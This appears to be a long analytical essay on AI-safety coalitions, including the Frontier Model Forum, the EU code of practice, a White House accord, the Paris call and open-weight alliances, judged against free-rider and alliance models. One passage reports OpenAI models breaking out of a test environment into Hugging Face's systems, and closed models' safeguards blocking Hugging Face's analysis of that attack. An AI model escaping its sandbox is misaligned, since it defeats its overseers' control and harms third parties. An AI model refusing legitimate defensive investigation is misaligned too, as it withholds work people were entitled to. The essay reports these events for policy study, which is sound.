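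There is little sign that xAI used free material in place of its own work. It published results on biology and cyber, two subjects on which the Forum has funded or published work, but none on automated AI research. If xAI were cutting back where others had already done the work, it would probably have done least on biology and cyber. xAI seems more likely to be running the tests that are available and easy to run, although one model card isn't enough evidence to be sure.

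Part of xAI's low score also comes from problems outside the Forum's main work. The reviewers gave the company an F for current harms after reports that people had used Grok to produce child sexual abuse material and to undress people in photographs. xAI can't have neglected image abuse in the hope that the Forum would deal with it.

Nvidia signed the White House commitments in September 2023 and met half of the indicators, but none of those on model weights. The institute doesn't grade Nvidia. Nvidia had no safety framework in March 2025 and published one later that year. The Frontier Model Forum began a public series of technical reports on such frameworks in April. Nvidia may have used these reports, which would mean the Forum helped an outsider do more on safety, but there is no direct evidence that Nvidia used them.

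Apple met only four of the 30 White House indicators. It had signed just five months before scoring ended, but that is a weak excuse for some of the gaps. Apple's models produce images and audio, yet it scored zero on labelling their output, and it was the only signatory that did not say which uses of its models were inappropriate. If Apple does build Siri on Google's Gemini, it gets much of its safety work from a Forum member under a contract, so it is a paying customer and the term free-rider doesn't fit it well.

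DeepSeek has published the least on safety. The Future of Life Institute found no tests for biological or cyber dangers in the documents for DeepSeek's V4 model, and DeepSeek has no safety framework. No binding national rule in China requires such tests. DeepSeek may have told CAICT more than it has made public. The company can read everything the Forum publishes, but because it reports no such tests, there is no evidence that it has used any of this material.

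### Meta inside the Forum

A member can also do less than its share. In December 2025, 18 months after Meta joined the Forum, the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) placed Meta among the "stragglers" with xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. By July 2026 Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, but its score was still closer to Z.ai's than to Google DeepMind's. The widest gap between adjacent companies in the ranking was between Google DeepMind and Meta, both members.

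Meta does better on the White House scores. It tied with Amazon for the lowest score among members but still finished well ahead of every outsider. It scored zero for protecting model weights, partly because it releases weights to the public, and released weights need no protection. But the commitment covered unreleased weights, and Meta had those too.

Meta's testing has since improved. Meta concluded that Muse Spark posed a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The reviewers noted that Meta had run more internal and external tests than before, though none covered manipulation. Membership can't explain the improvement, since Meta was a member throughout. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks at Meta, xAI and other companies to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, and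 its reviewers also saw a change of attitude after Meta reshuffled its leadership.

The better members also leave some expensive work undone. A human uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's ability to carry out a dangerous task. None of the nine companies ran one on the model that the index graded. These trials are expensive and their results would inform every developer, so the free-rider account predicts that firms will run too few of them, whether or not they belong to a coalition that sets no minimum.

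### Why members score higher

Members disclose more than outsiders in both studies. This could be because outsiders free-ride, or because of selection, meaning that careful companies are more likely to join. The Forum asks applicants for a safety record, so its members should score higher even if joining changed nothing. Similarly, Wang and colleagues suggest that the first signatories of the White House commitments already ran their businesses in ways that fitted the terms.

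Data on companies before and after they joined would help separate selection from the effect of membership. The Future of Life Institute published its first index in November 2024, six months after Amazon and Meta joined, so its grades can't show whether joining changed what Meta does.

Members may also score higher because they are bigger or closer to the frontier. Size alone is a poor explanation, since Nvidia and Apple are far richer than Anthropic and OpenAI and scored much lower on the White House commitments. Closeness to the frontier is a better one, because Salesforce and Palantir had less reason to test whether their models would help with biological weapons when those models were less likely to do so. The same is probably true of much of the September 2023 group.

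xAI is harder to explain this way. It has the money and has trained models near the frontier, yet it scored below Z.ai and Alibaba. It benefits from the Forum's work and, judging by what it discloses, does less than comparable members. That leaves the third condition, on which there is no evidence. A simpler explanation is that xAI's leadership gives safety a lower priority than its rivals do and would do so if the Forum didn't exist.

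Outsiders can also influence members, as with the pause pledges that now depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic or OpenAI relaxes a safeguard because a rival outside the coalition has none, that rival has lowered the coalition's effort. The standard free-rider model doesn't include this effect because it leaves out competition for customers.

### Laws that bind outsiders too

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Companies had promised to follow the White House commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Three laws now cover many of those issues, and they apply to a developer whether or not it belongs to a coalition.

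| Law | In force | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for new models since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, and report on catastrophic risks when releasing a model |
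| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's |

Under the EU Act, models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Both state laws require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also requires independent audits.

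xAI published the Grok 4.1 card before California's law took effect, while Meta published its Muse Spark report several months afterwards, so some of the difference in length may reflect the law. Reports on models that both companies release from 2026 onwards will make a fairer comparison.

The laws also reduce what a company saves by staying out. Suppose a full safety programme costs a developer 10 units a year, and the law requires work worth 7 from everyone. For an outsider that would otherwise do nothing, the law cuts the saving from 10 to 3. A developer that values membership at 4 would have stayed out before the law and joined afterwards. But the law may also lower the value of membership, because publishing a framework no longer makes a company look unusually responsible when its rivals have to publish one too. If the value falls to 2, the developer still stays out.

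The laws don't apply equally to every outsider. xAI almost certainly meets California's thresholds, but DeepSeek may not, since it is known for training models with relatively little computing power. California would also find it harder to enforce a penalty against a company in Hangzhou. Nvidia and Apple have enough revenue, but the law covers them only if they train a large enough model themselves. If Apple relies on Gemini, most of the duties fall on Google.

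For companies that the laws do cover, the penalties vary widely. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, about twice the estimated annual fee for the Forum. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's law also lets each developer choose its own thresholds. xAI could therefore comply fully with a framework much weaker than Anthropic's, although the law would make the difference easier to see.

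## Whether heavier terms mean fewer members

The free-rider account predicts that coalitions with heavier duties have fewer members. Six voluntary coalitions have now published both their terms and their members, which allows a rough test. They are the Forum, the Seoul commitments, the Chinese industry commitments, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a White House accord and a declaration from a meeting in Paris.

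### A ranking of the terms

Five features make terms heavy: duties specific enough that a firm could clearly fail them, a deadline, a check by someone outside the firm, a penalty, and an entry requirement, meaning anything a firm must pay or prove before it can join. In the table, a coalition scores 2 for each feature its terms clearly have, 1 for each they partly have and 0 for each they lack. The scores are based on the terms the first members signed, except for the Forum's, which are based on the more detailed criteria it wrote later.

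| Coalition | Specific duties | Deadline | Outside check | Penalty | Cost of entry | Total | First members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | More than 25 |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| White House accord (2026) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Paris call (2026) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
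| Chinese commitments (2024) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 17 |

Many of these scores are judgement calls. Seoul gets 1 for outside checking because anyone can see whether a firm has published a framework. A stricter scorer would give it 0 because its terms don't provide for an inspector, and it would then rank below the Forum. The Chinese commitments would rise from 1 to 3 if the score included the reports that CAICT asked for a few months after the signing. The totals also give the Forum's small fee the same weight as a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU code ranks first under any sensible scoring, but the order of the other five is much less certain.

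The last column does not rise from top to bottom, as it would if burdensome duties kept firms away. The heaviest terms have the most members and the lightest have the second most, while the Forum and Seoul have the same score but very different numbers of members. Six cases can't establish much, and the two at the extremes, the EU code and the Chinese commitments, both have state backing.

### The EU code of practice

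The code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way for developers of general-purpose models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. They must write a safety framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office, assess each model for risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of control, bring in outside evaluators unless an exception applies, and report serious incidents within days.

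The Commission's first list of signatories, published at the start of August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had already announced that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that the copyright terms overreached.

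Meta's refusal is the clearest case in any of these coalitions of a firm declining to join because of the terms. In that respect it supports the free-rider account. But Meta must still show the AI Office that it complies with the Act. By not signing, it avoids whatever the code adds to the Act but gives up the simpler way of proving compliance that signatories get. If the code's additional measures cost 2 units a year, a developer that would otherwise expect to spend 3 on lawyers and on answering the AI Office's questions will sign, however heavy the Act's own duties are. A developer that expects to spend only 1 will refuse. The weight of the whole package, which earns the code its score of 8, therefore has little effect on either decision.

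xAI's choice is awkward for the account in another way. The safety duties are the ones that produce a public good and that a free-rider ought to avoid, and xAI accepted those. It refused the chapters on transparency and copyright, where the costs are commercial and few other developers would benefit from its compliance.

Most of the code's many signatories are small companies that train no model capable enough for the safety chapter to apply, so the terms are fairly light for them. The chapter is likely to reach perhaps seven signatories: the six named above and xAI. That is close to the size of the Forum and the accord. Counting only these seven removes most of the evidence that heavy terms go with large coalitions, but it doesn't support the opposite claim, because they are most of the Western firms that could have qualified.

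### The White House accord

The accord is harder to reconcile with the idea that light terms attract members. President Trump released it on 29 September 2026 after a lunch for technology executives. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes the one-page document as having "no penalties and no timeline". Six firms signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

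Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to get into systems they shouldn't, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The accord scores only 1 for outside checking because it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own examiner. Elon Musk said afterwards that the signatories had agreed to "grading each other's homework", according to Asianet Newsable.

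Both the free-rider and the low-cost pledge accounts predict that a text like this will have many signatories. Mark Zuckerberg, whom Semafor and Politico identified as its main author, told reporters it was an accord "the whole industry could come to". Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos were at the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

Whether six is few depends on how many companies could have signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the heads of AMD and Palantir among the guests who did not sign, but a pledge about developing and deploying frontier models hardly concerned them, since AMD makes chips and Palantir mostly builds on other firms' models. Of the companies named as guests, about eight had a serious claim to train such models, counting Nvidia, and six of those eight signed. On that count the accord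 did rather well, and it had few signatories because few such companies were on the guest list.

That still leaves Microsoft and Amazon, whose absence is more informative than most because their leaders were present. Zuckerberg had circulated a draft beforehand, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support among the guests, so Microsoft and Amazon probably had a chance to sign. The duties are unlikely to have put them off, since both had accepted far more demanding ones in the EU code. The speed may have mattered more. The idea came out of a state dinner only the week before, and a large company's lawyers may want more time. Bezos no longer runs Amazon day to day and may not have been able to commit it. Or the two companies may have disliked signing a text that a competitor had written.

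The explanation about speed looks weaker after two months. On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories to set dates. The same six companies attended, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which it now owns. According to a Reuters report on CNA, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date they are to announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then.

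These dates raise the accord's score from 2 to 4, the same as the Forum's and Seoul's, and no signatory is known to have left. The free-rider account predicts departures if the new terms are burdensome, but they probably aren't. All six signatories already employ people who test their models, an auditor's fee is small compared with the cost of a training run, and there is still no penalty for missing a date. A firm that wanted to shirk would do better to stay and be late, as eight of the Seoul signatories were, than to leave an agreement with the president.

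### The Paris call

Six weeks after the lunch in Washington, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the American or Chinese governments.

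The text sounds stricter than the accord in places, but much of it is weaker than it first appears, and it sets no deadline. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of. They also promise to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, but they don't commit to using them at any particular point. They promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but if a country has no standards, they have nothing to comply with. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices", which would let a company carry on as before.

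Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call is too weak. The Canadian news site BetaKit also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

The list of members is slightly uncertain. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which appeared a day after the meeting, lists nine companies, omitting Sakana AI, and adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the six countries on the Canadian list. It also calls for progress on "verification", a word missing from the Canadian version. Sakana AI's omission seems more likely to be a clerical slip than a withdrawal over tougher terms, because one word in a preamble places no burden on members and news reports later that day still counted ten companies.

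### Seven firms and five lists

Comparing the sizes of whole coalitions mixes firms like OpenAI with firms that the duties barely affect. Tracking the same firms from one list to the next is a better test, and the table does this for the six Forum members and xAI. It omits the Chinese commitments, which none of them signed.

| Firm | EU code (8) | Forum (4) | Seoul (4) | Accord (2) | Paris call (2) |
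|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | In part | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Firms that joined | 5, and 1 in part | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The weight of the duties doesn't explain which texts Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. If it did, each firm would have a limit and would sign everything lighter than that. Anthropic and OpenAI fit this rule trivially, because they signed everything. The other three each accepted the heaviest terms on offer but left at least one of the lightest texts unsigned. Between the accord and the Paris call, Google signed only the accord and Microsoft only the call, so whichever text is heavier, one of the two firms left the lighter one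 unsigned.

Meta and xAI are less clear cases. If the shutdown clause makes the Paris call more demanding than Seoul, the call may have exceeded what Meta would accept. xAI would still be hard to explain, because the safety chapter it signed in Europe is more demanding than anything in the call.

The free-rider account could still be right if firms weigh particular clauses rather than the total. Microsoft, for example, might not mind reporting incidents to the AI Office but object to a new board committee. A scoring system that adds up five features would miss this. But nobody has specified in advance which clauses are burdensome for which firm, and without that the account would fit any pattern of signatures.

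The low-cost pledge model more easily explains why a firm might sign one pledge and not another, because it allows R, a firm's gain from being seen to sign, to differ between pledges. A company may expect to win goodwill by signing in Paris but not in Washington, or the reverse. When the duties are very light, small differences in R decide whether it signs. Light pledges should therefore attract not only larger but also less predictable groups of firms than heavy ones.

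### Convenors and invitations

Which firms sign depends quite a lot on who convenes the agreement. All six signatories of the White House accord are American. Of the ten in Paris, Mistral is French, Black Forest Labs is German, Domyn is Italian and Synthesia is British, and none of these four had signed anything in Washington that autumn. Seoul's list included two South Korean companies. Governments seem to recruit domestic firms first, then add well-known foreign firms that are willing to join.

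Some convenors can also reward or punish a firm. The European Commission is the strongest example, because it can make compliance easier to prove for a company that signs and can fine one that breaks the Act. The French president had nothing similar to offer Google. But this power can't be the whole explanation, because the White House has plenty of it over Microsoft and Amazon, both large government contractors, and neither signed.

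A coalition's size probably depends most on how many firms are invited. The best evidence is the 2023 White House commitments, whose signatories more than doubled in a year as the government offered much the same terms to other companies. The newer cases fit this pattern. The EU code was open to every provider of general-purpose models and has the most signatories, while the accord was offered to the guests at one lunch and has the fewest of the new cases.

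Invitations are harder to study than signatures, though, because convenors seldom say whom they asked. In Paris, the leaders of seven companies took part in person or by video, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so at least three of the ten signatories signed without their leader taking part. It is not publicly known whether Google, Meta and Amazon received the text beforehand. The call remains open to new signatures, and if those three companies still have not signed by the end of 2027, it will be more reasonable to conclude that they declined.

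There is also a risk of circularity, because a convenor that wants many members will write terms that many firms can accept, while one that wants strict terms may approach only the firms likely to agree. In the second case, the weight of the duties affects size through the convenor's choice of which firms to invite, before any firm decides whether to join. The free-rider model leaves this out because it treats the terms and the pool of possible members as given.

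### Three firms and a stricter body

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be the best test so far of whether firms will accept heavy duties that no law requires. As far as public reports show, it had not launched by early December 2026. OpenAI has confirmed that it is working on such a body with Google and Anthropic. Most of the detail comes from unnamed sources in one report by The Information. Stan (2026) could not independently verify that report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

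The founders have not yet settled who may join, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of that report. The body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. It would also decide which models are capable enough to need evaluation. The founders don't expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta, but the standards could apply to Meta later if its models cross that threshold.

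The reported history suggests that the group has three members because the government addressed three companies. The labs first wanted a body with federal oversight, which would have covered everyone. A draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang spoke against new regulation, and the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The group's three founders and heavy duties also fit the standard free-rider model, which predicts that number. But if this account is right, the group's size isn't the result of a fourth company calculating that it would do better outside.

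One possible reason the three would go ahead, knowing that rivals may escape the cost, is that they expect the rules to bind those rivals later. The six-firm example from the club account can show when this would be profitable. In that example, a firm's profit is driven by a term g, which falls by 6 for each unit that a duty adds to the firm's own costs and rises by 1 for each unit added to a rival's costs.

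| Who bears the duty | Change in a founder's g | Change in another firm's g |
|---|---|---|
| The three founders, at a cost of 1 each | −4 | +3 |
| All six firms, at a cost of 1 each | −1 | −1 |
| All six, at a cost of 1 for founders and 2 for the others | +2 | −5 |

Extending the rules to everyone still leaves the founders with a loss of 1, down from 4, so the hope of binding others isn't enough by itself. The founders come out ahead only if the rules burden their rivals at least a third more than they burden the founders, which could easily happen if the founders base the standards on tests and frameworks they already have. Even then, they lose 4 for each year they follow the rules alone and gain only 2 for each year the rules are binding. Recovering the loss from each year alone therefore takes about two years of binding rules, or four if there is only an even chance that the rules ever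 bind anyone.

The example leaves out the value of safety itself, and the founders may think the standards are worth having. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed the idea in July, wanted the United States to create the organisation and the industry to pay most of its costs. Either worry about dangerous models or a wish to burden competitors could lead someone to propose this. The Straits Times reported that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and wrote that the real dispute was over who writes the guardrails and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere would have to follow rules it hadn't written, so it has an interest in this too, but the example gives his complaint some support.

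The weak point of the reply is how voluntary rules would become binding. FINRA, the American body the founders want to imitate, has authority over brokers because federal law requires most of them to join. The planned Authority would have no such law behind it, and reports don't specify what enforcement powers it would have. It might gain some indirectly if insurers or large customers insisted on its certificates. Otherwise it would need support from Congress or the White House, where Meta and Nvidia have already helped stop one version of the plan.

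Those two companies may have used the same reasoning to favor milder terms. Zuckerberg wrote in his draft accord that its measures could one day enter law or regulation, and he circulated it within days of the first detailed report about the Authority. A firm that expects some rule to come has a motive to get a mild one signed early, just as a firm that already does expensive testing has a motive to get a strict one signed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the mild text while planning the strict one. Signing did them little harm, and if they had refused, they might have lost the government's help with the Authority.

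The Authority's first standards should suggest something about its founders' motives. If the standards require only what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already do, the founders bear almost none of the early loss, and Gomez's reading becomes more plausible. If the standards require expensive tests that the three now skip, such as human uplift trials, the founders will be paying for a public good before anyone else has to. The free-rider account would then predict that one of them will soon ask for weaker terms or leave.

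## Whether open-model and closed-model developers form rival alliances

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the Standards Authority together although they compete for many of the same customers. This is surprising under a fourth account of coalitions, in which a firm wants to belong to a large alliance but avoids its closest rivals, so an industry tends to divide into competing groups.

Openness is the obvious dividing line among AI developers. Some release a model's weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it, while others keep the weights private and charge for access. *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (Lazzaro, 2023) described an industry split into camps over this question. If each camp formed its own alliance, a developer might be missing from the Frontier Model Forum because it had joined a rival alliance.

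### The contest over Unix

Axelrod, Mitchell, Thomas and colleagues (1995), in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances*, modelled firms that choose between alliances promoting competing technical standards. A firm gains from a large alliance because a standard with many backers is more likely to win. It loses from having rivals as partners, and loses most from close rivals, because they will sell similar products built on the same standard. In simplified notation, a firm's utility from an alliance is

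U = S − aD − bC, with b greater than a

where S is the combined size of the members, D the combined size of the firm's distant rivals in the alliance, and C that of its close rivals. A split of the industry is stable if no firm would do better by switching sides. At least one stable split always exists, because rivalry in the model is mutual. Each switch that benefits a firm also raises a single score for the whole industry, and with a finite number of splits the score can't rise forever.

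The test case was a dispute over Unix, an operating system that AT&T created. In 1988 computer makers were splitting into two groups, each backing a different version. AT&T and Sun Microsystems led one group, Unix International. The founders of the other, the Open Software Foundation, included Apollo, DEC, Hewlett-Packard and IBM.

Axelrod and colleagues studied nine firms, measuring size mainly by share of the market for technical workstations. They treated the workstation specialists (Apollo, Intergraph, Silicon Graphics and Sun) as close rivals of one another, and likewise the general computer makers (AT&T, DEC, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Prime). Of the 256 ways to divide nine firms into two groups, counting the case where all nine join the same one, only two were stable in the model. One put AT&T, IBM, Prime and Sun against the other five and correctly placed every firm except IBM. The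 other put Sun with DEC and Hewlett-Packard and misplaced four firms.

Getting eight out of nine right is a good result, but less impressive than it sounds. Ten of the 256 possible splits have at most one error, so a random guess would do as well about 4% of the time, and at least one of two random guesses would do so about 8% of the time. AT&T's importance is also hard to measure by workstation sales, since it mattered mostly as the owner of Unix.

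The account's one error concerns the behaviour it is about. IBM joined DEC and Hewlett-Packard, two of its closest rivals, when all three were worried about AT&T's partnership with Sun. A common threat can evidently bring close rivals together, and the utility function has no term for such a threat.

### Who counts as a close rival in AI

The account's prediction for AI depends entirely on which developers count as close rivals. Suppose there are four developers of equal size: OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell access to closed models, and Meta and Mistral, which have released open ones. Let a be 0.5 and b be 2.5. Each partner adds 1 to S, so allying with a distant rival makes a firm 0.5 better off, and allying with a close rival makes it 1.5 worse off.

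| Close rivals are firms with | Stable split | A firm's gain from its partner | Its gain if it switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same business model | One closed and one open developer on each side | 0.5 | −1 |
| The other business model | Closed developers on one side, open on the other | 0.5 | −3 |

The first definition seems more natural because OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers. But under that definition, the account predicts mixed alliances, with OpenAI and Anthropic on opposite sides. It predicts an open camp and a closed camp only if OpenAI fears free models more than it fears Anthropic.

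That fear would be reasonable. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), a victory for open models would make AI more like a commodity and could squeeze both companies' margins as they prepare to go public. The second definition is therefore the one to test here, though someone who expected mixed alliances could cite the same model.

### The AI Alliance and Meta's second membership

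IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 companies, universities and research bodies. The alliance planned to build tests and a catalogue of safety tools, support open models, train people in AI, and promote software for a wider range of AI chips. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere among the companies that had not joined.

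None of the Frontier Model Forum's four founders had joined the AI Alliance, and neither of the Alliance's founders belonged to the Forum, so developers appeared that winter to be split into two camps.

Meta ended this neat division five months later by joining the Forum. At the AI Alliance's launch, Meta executive Nick Clegg had said the alliance would help its members make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". Adopting one version of Unix made it costly for a computer maker to back another, but Meta could share safety findings with OpenAI and work on open tools with IBM at the same time. Neither group's published terms required it to choose between them.

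Nvidia's absence fits the account better than the absence of any model developer. The founding members included AMD, Intel and Cerebras, which all compete with Nvidia in AI chips. Software that works well on many kinds of chip would make it easier for customers to leave Nvidia. It is not publicly known whether anyone invited the company.

### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 the US government was debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. One of them, Kimi K3, performed nearly as well as the best American systems. On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published a letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The first signatories included IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Nvidia.

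The list of signatories initially looked like strong evidence for two camps. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all absent, and *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reported that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Microsoft was an exception, since it sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, and the list on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) included Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Five of the Forum's six members had signed. Testing the first day's list would have given the opposite result from testing the list three days later.

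Anthropic was the exception, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained its absence. In a post on the company's website, Anthropic denied ever having wanted a ban on open models, called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and agreed with much of the letter. Amodei disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried especially about biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

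Critics suspected that Anthropic stayed out to protect its business. But Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out that Google and OpenAI signed, though they depend on the same closed business model. A shared motive can't explain why only Anthropic stayed out. Its beliefs about risk, or a greater willingness to disagree in public, seem to be more likely explanations.

Signing also required very little of Google and OpenAI, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to release a model, pay a fee or share a tool. Its signatories are therefore not a coalition in the sense used for the Forum. Nearly every firm will sign a pledge like this unless it objects to the wording.

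### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes the group's purpose as building and sharing open tools that protect software and AI agents. Nvidia is contributing models, data and research software. Microsoft is contributing a system of AI agents that looks for exploitable bugs, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, is contributing a safe file format for model weights.

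The group based its main argument on a recent attack in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu), on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 actions.

Launch-day counts of the founders differ. Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* gives 27, and The Next Web gives 37. Nvidia later extended its list to more than 120 names and called all of them "inaugural partners", so the list doesn't show who joined after launch. It included Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. It also included Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025.

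If open and closed developers are close rivals, the account predicts that big sellers of closed models would stay out, as three did. Meta and xAI fit the account less well. Meta signed the letter on its first day and had released its Llama models openly, yet it stayed off the list and didn't publicly explain why. xAI sells access to its Grok models, but it joined and said it planned to release their weights.

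Z.ai is missing too, even though its model supplied the group's best example. No leading Chinese open-model developer is on the list or signed the letter, whose title refers to *American* leadership. Axios describes China as dominating the supply of open models, so a purely economic split between open and closed developers would have put Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot at the centre of the open camp. Politics seems to have mattered more than business model here, as it did for the Forum.

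### The firms that cross the line

| Firm | Frontier Model Forum | AI Alliance at launch | Open-weights letter | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | No |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes, from 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| IBM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
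| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes, through SpaceX | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft is the clearest case of a firm on both sides. It co-founded the Forum, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits it with shepherding the letter. Microsoft earns money from its cloud whether customers run OpenAI's models or free ones. Amazon is in much the same position.

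Nvidia sells chips to both open and closed developers, so another good model of either kind tends to increase its sales. Its interest in open models has more to do with selling the chips they run on than with avoiding rivals, and the utility function leaves this motive out. The absence of AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, from the Open Secure AI Alliance fits the account better, especially since AMD signed the letter. But Intel signed the letter and also joined the alliance.

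IBM belongs to every open group in the table but has never joined the Forum. This is weak evidence for two camps, because IBM would probably fail the Forum's capability test anyway.

Nvidia also runs a smaller group in which business model predicts membership much better. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* describes a venture, announced in March 2026, whose members develop open models on Nvidia's computers, starting with one built with Mistral. By August Nvidia listed twelve partners, including Mistral, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. None was a Forum member. Like the Unix groups, the members are building a shared product, so a firm that sells closed models has an obvious reason not to join. Yet several of the partners develop competing open language models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that close rivals avoid each other.

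### Whether close rivals avoid each other

The Forum is the strongest evidence against that idea. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already competing directly when they founded it with Microsoft, and they have since agreed to share information about their models' weaknesses. Financial ties between some members may have helped, but OpenAI and Anthropic have none with each other.

One explanation is that safety work doesn't increase competition between partners the way a shared technical standard does in Axelrod and colleagues' model. Two computer makers that adopt the same version of Unix make it easier for customers to switch between them, but ChatGPT and Claude don't become more alike when OpenAI tells Anthropic about a new jailbreak. If the penalties in the four-firm example fell to 0.1 for a distant rival and 0.3 for a close one, every partner would be worth having, and the only stable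 outcome would be one alliance of all four firms.

Real safety coalitions are not that inclusive. However, the model lets a firm join whichever side it likes, while the Forum's board can refuse an applicant. xAI's absence is therefore weak evidence of whether xAI avoids OpenAI or OpenAI avoids xAI. Both companies do appear on less exclusive lists, including the Seoul commitments and the White House accord.

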